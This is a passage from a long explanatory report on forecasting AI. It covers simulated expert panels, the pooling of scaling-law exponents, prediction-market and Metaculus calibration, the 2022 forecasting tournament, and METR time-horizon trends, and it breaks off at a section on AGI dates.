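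The panels that have been tested were made of AI models. Lorenz and Fritz took three cybersecurity benchmarks, removed each AI system's score in turn, and asked a simulated panel to estimate it from the remaining scores. For the two best-known models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the mean of the other systems' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But the true value fell within the panellists' plausible ranges only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz didn't ask for 90% ranges, so this isn't a formal failure, but a reader who treated them as 90% ranges would be misled.

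This is also a much easier task than estimating uplift. The panel could see how similar systems had scored, and it lost most of its accuracy when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and benchmarks. Predicting missing test scores well doesn't show that a panel can judge how much damage criminals would do with a given system.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared the simulated panels with the human ones. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more worried group in the pilot workshop by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The comparison can't show which group was right, but it helped expose a badly worded question in the ransomware study. The AI panels had given much lower figures for ransom payments than the human panels, and their written reasoning showed that most had included victims who pay nothing in the average. With clearer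 wording, GPT-5.1's figures came within 6% of the human median.

### What crime figures could show

The obvious way to test the models is to check whether losses rise as predicted. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI says it hasn't yet compared its models with real incidents and calls that comparison an essential step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) says, for example, that a model's builders should review it if it predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures show no change.

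Such a review would probably be inconclusive. The models assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defences stay the same. If losses didn't rise, the models' builders could reasonably blame those assumptions instead of the experts' estimates. The figures for attacks without AI are also uncertain, because criminals don't report failed attempts and victims often don't report attacks.

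The forecast that comes closest to being scorable is from a different panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports AI experts' predictions, made in May and June 2026, of the cybercrime losses that the FBI publishes each year. Those losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Year | Median forecast if AI progress is slow | Median forecast if AI progress is rapid |
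|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The 2026 figure will be the first to test these forecasts, but it may not be good evidence about AI's effect. Losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, and one more year at that pace would bring them to about $27 billion, between the two forecasts. The total covers every kind of online crime that victims report, and many of the forecasters expected fraud to drive the increase. Losses could reach $31 billion because of scams alone, which would leave the estimates for ransomware against small companies untested.

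Organisers could get an earlier and more relevant test by adding calibration questions about the near future. They could ask the same nine experts how many small companies will report ransomware attacks next year, or what the median payment will be, and score the answers when the figures are published. The scores would at least show whose ranges are too narrow.

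## Scaling exponents: pooling the published fits

Language model performance can be studied in controlled experiments, unlike cybercrime losses. A laboratory with enough computers can train models of many sizes and record how well each one does. The usual measure is the loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next in a text. Developers can lower the loss by giving the model more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or by training it on more tokens (words or pieces of words). Both increase compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, which is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

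A scaling law is a formula, usually a power law, that researchers fit to such runs. The one they have argued about most gives the best model size N for a compute budget C:

N = k × C^a

Here k is a constant and a is the scaling exponent. If a is 0.5, a developer with 100 times the compute should use 10 times the parameters (100^0.5 = 10) and 10 times the tokens.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) recommended very large models and relatively little data, with the optimal number of parameters growing as compute to the power 0.73. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found an exponent of about 0.5. With 100 times the compute, the 2020 exponent implies 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens, while the 2022 exponent implies 10 times as many of each. Between the two papers, developers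 built models of up to 530 billion parameters and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla performed clearly better. In a smaller test, they trained one model of the size each law recommended for the same compute budget, and the model sized by their law again performed better. These tests are good evidence that the 2020 law recommended models that were too large, but a few runs aren't enough to estimate an exponent precisely.

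### What caused the gap

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used a single schedule, planned for about 130 billion tokens, and took the results for shorter runs from partway through it, before the rate had fallen much. This made training on less data look worse than it was.

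In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) checked this with more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. They first reproduced the 2020 setup, then corrected it step by step.

| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 setup, reproduced | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Compute of the last layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
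| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning rate lowered during each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimizer tuned for each model size, learning rate not lowered | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The reproduced figures are above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, which his team lowered to 0.73 to correct for processing too many tokens per step.

The biggest single change came from counting the compute used by a model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The 2020 paper left this layer out, which understates the total by about 10% for the larger models in Porian's set and about 90% for the smallest. Warmup, the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises, mattered too. Kaplan's team used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, and at low compute budgets the best training run for a small model would have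 ended before the warmup did. Lowering the learning rate during the run, which Hoffmann's team had suspected, changed the exponent by only 0.03.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the disagreement to how parameters are counted. They trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters, but 0.74 when they excluded the embedding parameters, which store the vocabulary. They also used the Chinchilla law to simulate results for models as small as Kaplan's, and got 0.74 to 0.78 with the embeddings excluded. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model's parameters and a negligible share of a large one's, so the two counts agree only at large scale.

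The two papers differ on how much each cause contributed, but both give an exponent near 0.5. Averaging the published exponents in 2022 would have given about 0.6, halfway between a mistaken figure and a roughly correct one. Researchers found the right answer by repeating the experiment and looking for the mistake, and pooling published results involves neither step.

### One set of runs, several exponents

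Hoffmann's team estimated the exponent in three ways from overlapping sets of runs. Taking the best run at each level of compute gave 0.50, with an 80% interval from 0.488 to 0.502. Fitting a parabola to the losses at each fixed budget gave 0.49 (0.462 to 0.534). The last method fitted one formula to all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, D is the number of tokens, and E is a lower bound on any model's loss. The exponent a equals β/(α + β), which gave 0.46, with an interval from 0.454 to 0.455.

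That last interval doesn't overlap with either of the others. It is also so narrow that a fixed-effect meta-analysis of the three fits would give that fit more than 99% of the weight and return a pooled exponent of 0.455.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit. They didn't have the data, so they reconstructed 245 runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, and left out five that fitted badly. Their exponent was 0.51. To measure its uncertainty, they drew 240 runs at random from these, allowing repeats, and refitted the formula, 4,000 times in all. The standard error was about 0.018, so an 80% interval would be almost 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times the published width. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would take about 2,500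 times as many runs, or 600,000. Hoffmann's team had trained a little over 400 models.

The cause was a software problem, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The fitting program adjusts the formula until further changes make little difference. The team had given it the average error per run instead of the total, which made every improvement look tiny, so the program stopped too early. It also stopped early on each resampled data set, so the estimates hardly moved from their starting point and looked very certain. The published formula implied that the best model is trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. The re-fit implies about 20, which agrees with the team's other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

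Two later papers provide useful checks on parts of this analysis, though neither adds new training runs. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, decoded the same chart with automatic software and got an interval about 0.045 wide. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the stated parameter counts differ by up to 15% from those implied by the models' dimensions, but that using one set or the other made no meaningful difference to the fit.

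The standard error of 0.018 is probably too small as well, because it leaves out uncertainty about the choice of formula, runs and measure of error. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, fitted the same formula to 217 of the reconstructed runs and got 0.557 or 0.567, depending on whether they measured errors in the loss or in its logarithm. Both are at least two standard errors from Besiroglu's 0.51.

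Even with the data and formula fixed, a wide range of curves may fit about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed one, and looked for other curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest training run, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in one data set and 146 in another. Part of that range reflects poor fitting by the standard method, whose error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

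### Are these independent estimates of one quantity?

The scaling literature has fewer independent studies than papers. Besiroglu, Sun and Xiao, Schaeffer, Czech, and Mlodozeniec and Frei all analysed Hoffmann's runs, as did Liu and Gore (2026) in *Neural Scaling Universality*. A meta-analysis should count those runs only once.

Many papers also leave out information a meta-analyst needs. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 19 came with analysis code and 17 with scores or saved models. Fifteen didn't explain how they counted parameters or compute, a choice that Porian's experiments suggest can move the exponent by 0.15. Only 13 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Another survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), sorts scaling laws by task and training stage but doesn't produce a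 pooled number.

Different definitions can also make compatible results look contradictory. Besides the best model size, Kaplan and Hoffmann both estimated how fast the loss falls with compute. Pearce and Song report exponents of 0.057 for the whole loss and 0.178 for only the part above the floor E, so the roughly threefold difference does not by itself show a conflict.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 and the floor is 1.8. With 100 times the compute, the 2020 and 2022 laws nearly agree, predicting losses of 2.31 and 2.33. With 10,000 times the compute, they predict 1.77 and 2.03, and the 2020 figure is below the floor. The 2020 exponent, 0.057, applies to the total loss, while the 2022 exponent, 0.178, applies to the loss above the floor, so their average would describe neither. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026)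 lists published exponents, including a case where the same data give 0.044 or 0.065, depending on the floor.

The choice of formula matters too. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) argue that Hoffmann's formula is wrong to treat model size and data as separate, because the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. They added one parameter to link the two. This cut the average error in predicting the loss of the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another team's. At the scale of the largest current models, the two formulas' best token-to-parameter ratios differ by a factor of 100.

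Such large disagreements persist partly because the loss curve is almost flat near the best size, so the runs contain little information about exactly where the best size is. For the same reason, getting the size somewhat wrong wastes little compute. Czech and colleagues estimate that the method Meta used for its Llama 3 model recommended about 60% too many tokens, which wasted only 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million.

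Researchers also disagree about whether a single exponent exists. Liu and Gore argue that the exponents follow from general features of today's models and are the same whatever the training text. Their theory gives an α and β of one third each, and so an exponent of 0.5 for model size. If they are right, differences between studies come from chance and mistakes, and a fixed-effect average of sound studies would be appropriate. They point out that two estimates of β for Chinchilla, 0.28 and 0.37, are both close to a third, but estimates that far apart from the same experiment are weak evidence for an exact value.

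Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, argue the opposite, that the differences between studies are real heterogeneity. They predicted the data exponent from how quickly the link between two words weakens with distance and how quickly the next word becomes easier to predict with more context. Their predictions closely matched experiments on two very different collections of text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) likewise reports that exponents changed steadily as the training text became simpler. In particle physics, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports that changing the mix of training data shifted the best use of compute from an even split strongly towards more data.

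### Seven published exponents

Czech and colleagues list published exponents for model size from many fields, ranging from 0.36 to 0.78. The table below covers only ordinary language models trained mostly on web text, with one figure per group. It combines rows from their list with Llama 3, the Chinchilla re-fit and Porian's final result. For Llama 3, Meta published an exponent of 0.537 for tokens, which leaves 0.463 for model size.

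| Training runs by | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, re-fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.513 |
| DeepSeek (2024), newer data | 0.524 |
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | 0.463 |
| Porian and colleagues, RefinedWeb | 0.497 |
| xLSTM study (2025), standard model | 0.575 |
| OLMo study (2025), standard model | 0.458 |

Several of these figures have no standard error, so the random-effects weights can't be calculated and a plain average has to do.

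| | All seven | Without the 2020 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Standard deviation | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 95% prediction interval | 0.29 to 0.78 | 0.38 to 0.63 |
| Growth in model size for 100 times the compute | 4 to 37 times | 6 to 18 times |

This prediction interval already includes the next study's own error, and it assumes that the next study resembles these.

Leaving out the 2020 figure is reasonable because later work found specific faults in it. But a reviewer in 2022 couldn't have known about them, and a rule that drops outliers might have dropped whichever of the two figures looked less familiar. The six remaining figures support an exponent near 0.5, though the interval still allows growth in model size to differ by a factor of three.

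Czech's list has two more DeepSeek exponents for other training data, 0.450 and 0.578, so DeepSeek's three figures span as wide a range as those of the six groups. This fits the view that the exponent depends on the data, although errors in the individual fits could also explain the range.

The table omits the constant k. Two laws can share an exponent of 0.5 even though one gives 10 tokens per parameter at every budget and the other gives 40. The table also leaves out any unpublished measurements from the leading companies, and its largest run, Llama 3, dates from 2024. It covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

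Companies also spend compute on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, and on letting a model work longer or try repeatedly before it answers. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer's survey includes reinforcement-learning studies that measure game ratings or reward scores instead of loss, so their exponents shouldn't be averaged with exponents for loss.

Exponents for repeated attempts depend on the benchmark. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the average failure rate over a whole benchmark falls as a power law with the number of attempts, even though the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially. A few very hard problems dominate the average once the model has solved the rest.

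Suppose a model's chances of solving each problem in one attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After k attempts, the share still unsolved is 1/(k + 1), which for large k is a power law with an exponent of 1. With enough very hard problems, the exponent could instead be 0.5. Pooling such exponents across benchmarks would mostly average the difficulty of the questions.

### The record of physical constants

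If Liu and Gore are right, a scaling exponent is something like a physical constant, which should be easy to pool. But in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2012, first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared older published values of physical constants with later, much more accurate ones and found that the older values' stated errors were repeatedly too small.

In 1929, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,796 kilometres per second as the speed of light, give or take 4. In 1941 he changed this to 299,776, with the same stated error. The accepted value is now 299,792.458, so his estimate had become less accurate after twelve more years of measurements.

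The same pattern appeared more widely in later checks. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, looked at repeated measurements of physical quantities, along with population and energy projections. He described the large errors with an exponential distribution, which makes them much more likely than a bell curve does. *Not Normal* (2016) covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. Disagreements of more than five standard errors were up to 100,000 times as common as a bell curve predicts.

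A stated error usually covers the chance variation that researchers can see in their own data. It leaves out faults in the equipment or method, which repeating the measurement doesn't remove. In scaling studies, the way of counting parameters is one such fault. Porian's reproduction of the 2020 setup on RefinedWeb gave a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.85 for the exponent, and after the corrections the interval was 0.49 to 0.50. Both intervals are narrow, but they are far apart, so it would be sensible to treat even the best current interval as too narrow.

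### Why crowds get other questions

A crowd could in principle forecast an exponent, and its members might allow for mistakes that a fitted interval doesn't include. But an exponent, like other parameters, never resolves. Two honest judges could get 0.51 and 0.57 from the same training runs, and the companies with the most relevant runs may never publish them.

Benchmark scores and the compute used for large training runs are easier to ask forecasters about than scaling exponents, since a question can name a test or a published estimate and a date. Hoffmann's paper includes one such forecast, comparing Chinchilla's score on a broad exam-style test with the predictions of 73 forecasters. The only outside figure it gives for the exponent is Kaplan's.

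An organiser could make a question about the exponent workable by fixing the details in advance, for example by asking what value Besiroglu's published code will return for the next set of at least 200 training runs that a laboratory releases, with all parameters counted. Forecasters would probably start from 0.5, as the replication forecasters started from published results, so their median might add little. The width of their ranges would be more informative, because the organiser could compare it with the width of the table's range, 0.38 to 0.63, and later check which range contained the answer.

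## AI benchmark results: forecasts made in advance and what happened

Benchmarks are the standard tests on which developers compare AI systems. Forecasts of benchmark scores can usually be checked within a few years, unlike forecasts of scaling exponents. Crowds have also forecast many thousands of events outside AI, and their record there gives some idea of how accurate their benchmark forecasts will be.

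### Crowds on ordinary questions

*The knowability of the future* covers about one million resolved prediction-market contracts from four platforms and twelve subject areas. Overall, events happened about as often as the market prices implied, even early on, when traders had little information. The study also found systematic biases. An average over so many contracts can hide large errors in a single subject.

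Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, looked for such errors in 353 million trades on two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. For each subject and each length of time before the outcome, Le fitted

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

If a is 0 and b is 1, prices can be read as probabilities. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so likely events are too cheap and unlikely ones too expensive. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme. The table uses Le's values of b for Kalshi, with a set to 0, to calculate how often an event priced at 70 cents would happen.

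| Subject | Last hour before the outcome | One week to one month before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 74% | 81% |
| Finance | 69% | 77% | 73% |
| Cryptocurrency | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 72% | 69% |
| Weather | 64% | 73% | 76% |

Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every range, and Polymarket had the same problem. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days. When Le checked with a more flexible curve, events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather. In a mixture of three political contracts to seven weather contracts, all priced at 75 cents, the events would therefore happen almost exactly 75% of the time, and the prices would look perfectly calibrated. About half of the variation in b is probably noise, so the smaller differences in the table may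 not be real.

Le's analysis has no category for AI and excludes trades below 5 cents or above 95 cents, so its results don't show how far to trust a market that puts a catastrophe at 1%. Prices in such markets can also move quickly. According to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, a Polymarket price for the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic in 2026 stood at 19% after a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship that May, and later fell to 5%.

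### Metaculus on AI questions

Metaculus has asked about AI for years, and its staff published a review of its early record on those questions. They scored 64 yes-or-no questions with the Brier score and 88 numerical questions with the continuous ranked probability score, which is in effect the average Brier score over every question of the form "will the answer be below x?"

| | Yes-or-no questions | Numerical questions |
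|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction (weighted by past accuracy and extremized) | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline (50%, or all values equally likely) | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The staff were responding to a claim that the community's AI forecasts were "near chance", which was based on a subset of the questions where the score was 0.237. They also simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd that made the same forecasts, and it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So 64 questions are too few to show whether the crowd was calibrated.

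The 50% baseline is easy to beat. If 30% of the questions had resolved "yes", someone who forecast 30% every time would have scored 0.21, about the same as the community. The numerical results are better evidence of skill, although "all values equally likely" is also an undemanding baseline.

Extremizing helped on the yes-or-no questions and slightly hurt on the numerical ones. One of the analysts wrote in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numerical questions, and extremizing made that worse.

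### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons forecast 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. On four measures of AI progress, both the superforecasters and the specialists had given low probabilities to what happened.

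| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, an exam-style test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results all depend on how fast AI improves in general, so they are not independent. If they were, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and multiplying the experts' would give about 1 in 500. But someone who thought fast progress had a 10% chance could reasonably have given about 10% to each result and to all four together. The four surprises are therefore closer to one wrong judgment about the pace of AI than to four separate mistakes, and that makes them weak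 evidence that experts will do better on the next AI question.

The experts did worse on the climate questions, which may be another reason for caution. Both groups expected green technology to advance much faster than it did.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
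| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both areas, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This optimism made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect more progress from it, whether or not that progress occurs.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile.

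The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individual forecasters did not beat either of two crude rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

That result depends heavily on which questions were asked. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on those. A no-change rule would have missed all four AI results, yet it beat most individuals overall. So the tournament does not show that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores. On the olympiad question there was hardly a trend to extend, because AI systems had almost no olympiad results in 2022.

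The organisers had also hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose views on long-term dangers to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Chance error in the accuracy scores would push the correlations towards zero, so a weak link could still exist. More of the questions resolve in 2030 and will allow a better test.

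### How a trend forecast is made

An analyst makes a trend forecast by collecting published measurements of one quantity over time, choosing a scale on which they fall roughly on a straight line, and extending the line. This is a simple kind of literature synthesis that estimates a rate of change, whereas a meta-analysis estimates an average.

The choice of scale can change a forecast substantially. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 40% to 70% in a year. A straight line in percentage points reaches 100% a year later. A straight line in log-odds reaches 89%, because it assumes that each further point is harder to gain near the top. Both lines fit the two scores perfectly, so the analyst needs other grounds for choosing between them.

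The best-known trend in AI avoids the ceiling by measuring task length, which has no upper limit. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI agents, meaning systems that work through a task in many steps using tools. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of the task.
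2. It runs each AI model six times on every task.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon, which is shorter, is where it crosses 80%.
4. It plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling gives a straight line.

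The newsletter Understanding AI puts the horizon of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019, at about two seconds. METR puts the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. That is 12 doublings in 78 months, or one every six and a half months, close to the seven months METR estimated from all the models in its first paper. According to Understanding AI, AI systems would be able to do month-long tasks in 2028 if the pace held.

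For models up to March 2025, steady doubling fitted METR's measurements much better than a straight line in hours or a curve that shoots up to infinity at some date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which starts out like steady doubling and later flattens, because the measurements so far all come from the steep part and small changes in them would move the predicted ceiling enormously. This is a good reason not to fit an S-curve, but growth could still flatten.

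A trend like this should predict better than a crowd when researchers have measured the quantity many times in the same way, whatever drives it keeps changing at a similar pace, and the forecast extends only slightly beyond the data. A crowd has a better chance when people know of something about to change that pace.

### The 2026 panel and the time horizon

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median answers. The table compares them with projections that extend the 1.5-hour record at two of METR's past growth rates, as summarised in ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5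 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Public, median | 3 hours |
| Experts, median | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters, median | 3.5 hours |
| Trend, doubling every 210 days (long-run rate) | 3.5 hours |
| Trend, doubling every 135 days (rate in 2025) | 5.6 hours |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts almost exactly matched the long-run trend, although growth had been faster than that trend for more than a year.

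On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The highest published horizon had doubled in 18 days and was already close to the median forecasts for the end of December. Part of this jump reflects METR's schedule. Measuring a model takes at least one to two weeks and METR skips some releases, so a record can stand for a while after a better model exists. Forecasts of the highest published figure therefore depend partly on which models METR will test, and when.

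The newest figures come from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The increase from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours is about four doublings in 15 months, which fits that rate, even though METR changed its tasks in between.

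METR's headline horizons are for 50% success, so a working week is probably not the answer to the panel's question about 80%. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time, which suggests that the model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, or five or more times its 80% horizon. If the ratio is similar for the newest models, a rough conversion of a 40-hour 50% horizon gives an 80% horizon of up to about 8 hours. The panel's median forecasts for when the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Even an 80% horizon of 4 hours would be above all three groups' medians for the end of 2026.

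As in the 2022 tournament, forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters were the more cautious group in 2022, but this time they expected AI to reach the 8-hour mark earlier than the experts did.

### How the trend breaks

Extending the seven-month trend would also have given too low a forecast. Greenblatt estimates that the doubling time fell from a historical 210 days to about 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and a 3.6-month doubling time is about 110 days. Over one year, a quantity grows 3.3-fold if it doubles every 210 days and 10-fold if it doubles every 110 days.

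Forecasts of faster progress can also be wrong. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that progress would be very fast in 2025 because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Those arguments implied that the 50% horizon might reach 8 hours by August, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two. Forecasts based on the long-run average were then wrong in 2026, so a reasonable compromise is to extend the recent rate but give a wide range for the doubling time.

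One reason for a wide range is that AI may now be speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. This would be a new cause of growth that a line fitted to past data leaves out. The estimate surprised Lifland and colleagues enough that they moved their own forecasts earlier.

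The measurements also become less reliable as the horizon grows, because building long tasks and timing people on them is expensive. METR's January 2026 update doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more to 31, but METR (2026) had human completion times for only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the others. Even with the larger set, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate.

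By June, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the limits of new models. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged the model a "roughly on-trend" advance, based partly on information about earlier trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic. That is a sensible guess, but because it relies partly on the earlier trend, it isn't strong evidence that the trend is continuing.

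ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with uncertain human task times instead of exact ones. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would shift the date of any milestone by about four months, which matters little for a forecast of 2030 but a lot for a forecast of the end of this year. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

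In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that equal multiples of task length are equal steps in difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models whose time horizons were growing through that range therefore seemed to improve faster than they really did. This can't explain the rapid growth since GPT-5, whose time horizon was already past two hours.

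The tasks in METR's suite are cleaner than the ordinary work people care about. They are self-contained, and a program can check most of the answers. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

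Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own staff's work. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply.

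Part of this gap probably comes from how Naam made the comparison. The 26.7 hours was converted from a general index of benchmark scores, not measured by METR, and it is more than three times the 8 hours that the rough conversion above allows. The ratios are also smaller for matched models, at 33 and 41. Some tasks that staff give to AI may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the real-work horizons. Naam also has little data from Anthropic. But even a tenfold gap would be too large to ignore. Because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, a forecaster can be right about METR's next number and still badly misjudge how much of a company's research AI can take over.

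## Dates for artificial general intelligence: surveys, models and reviews of them

METR's time horizons track progress on software tasks, but much of the policy debate is about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can. There is no agreed definition of AGI and no agreement that it has arrived, so forecasts of its date can't yet be checked against the actual date.

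A reviewer of AGI dates can pool only opinions and models. Modellers often guess their inputs or take them from other people's estimates, so several papers may provide little more evidence than one.

### Current dates

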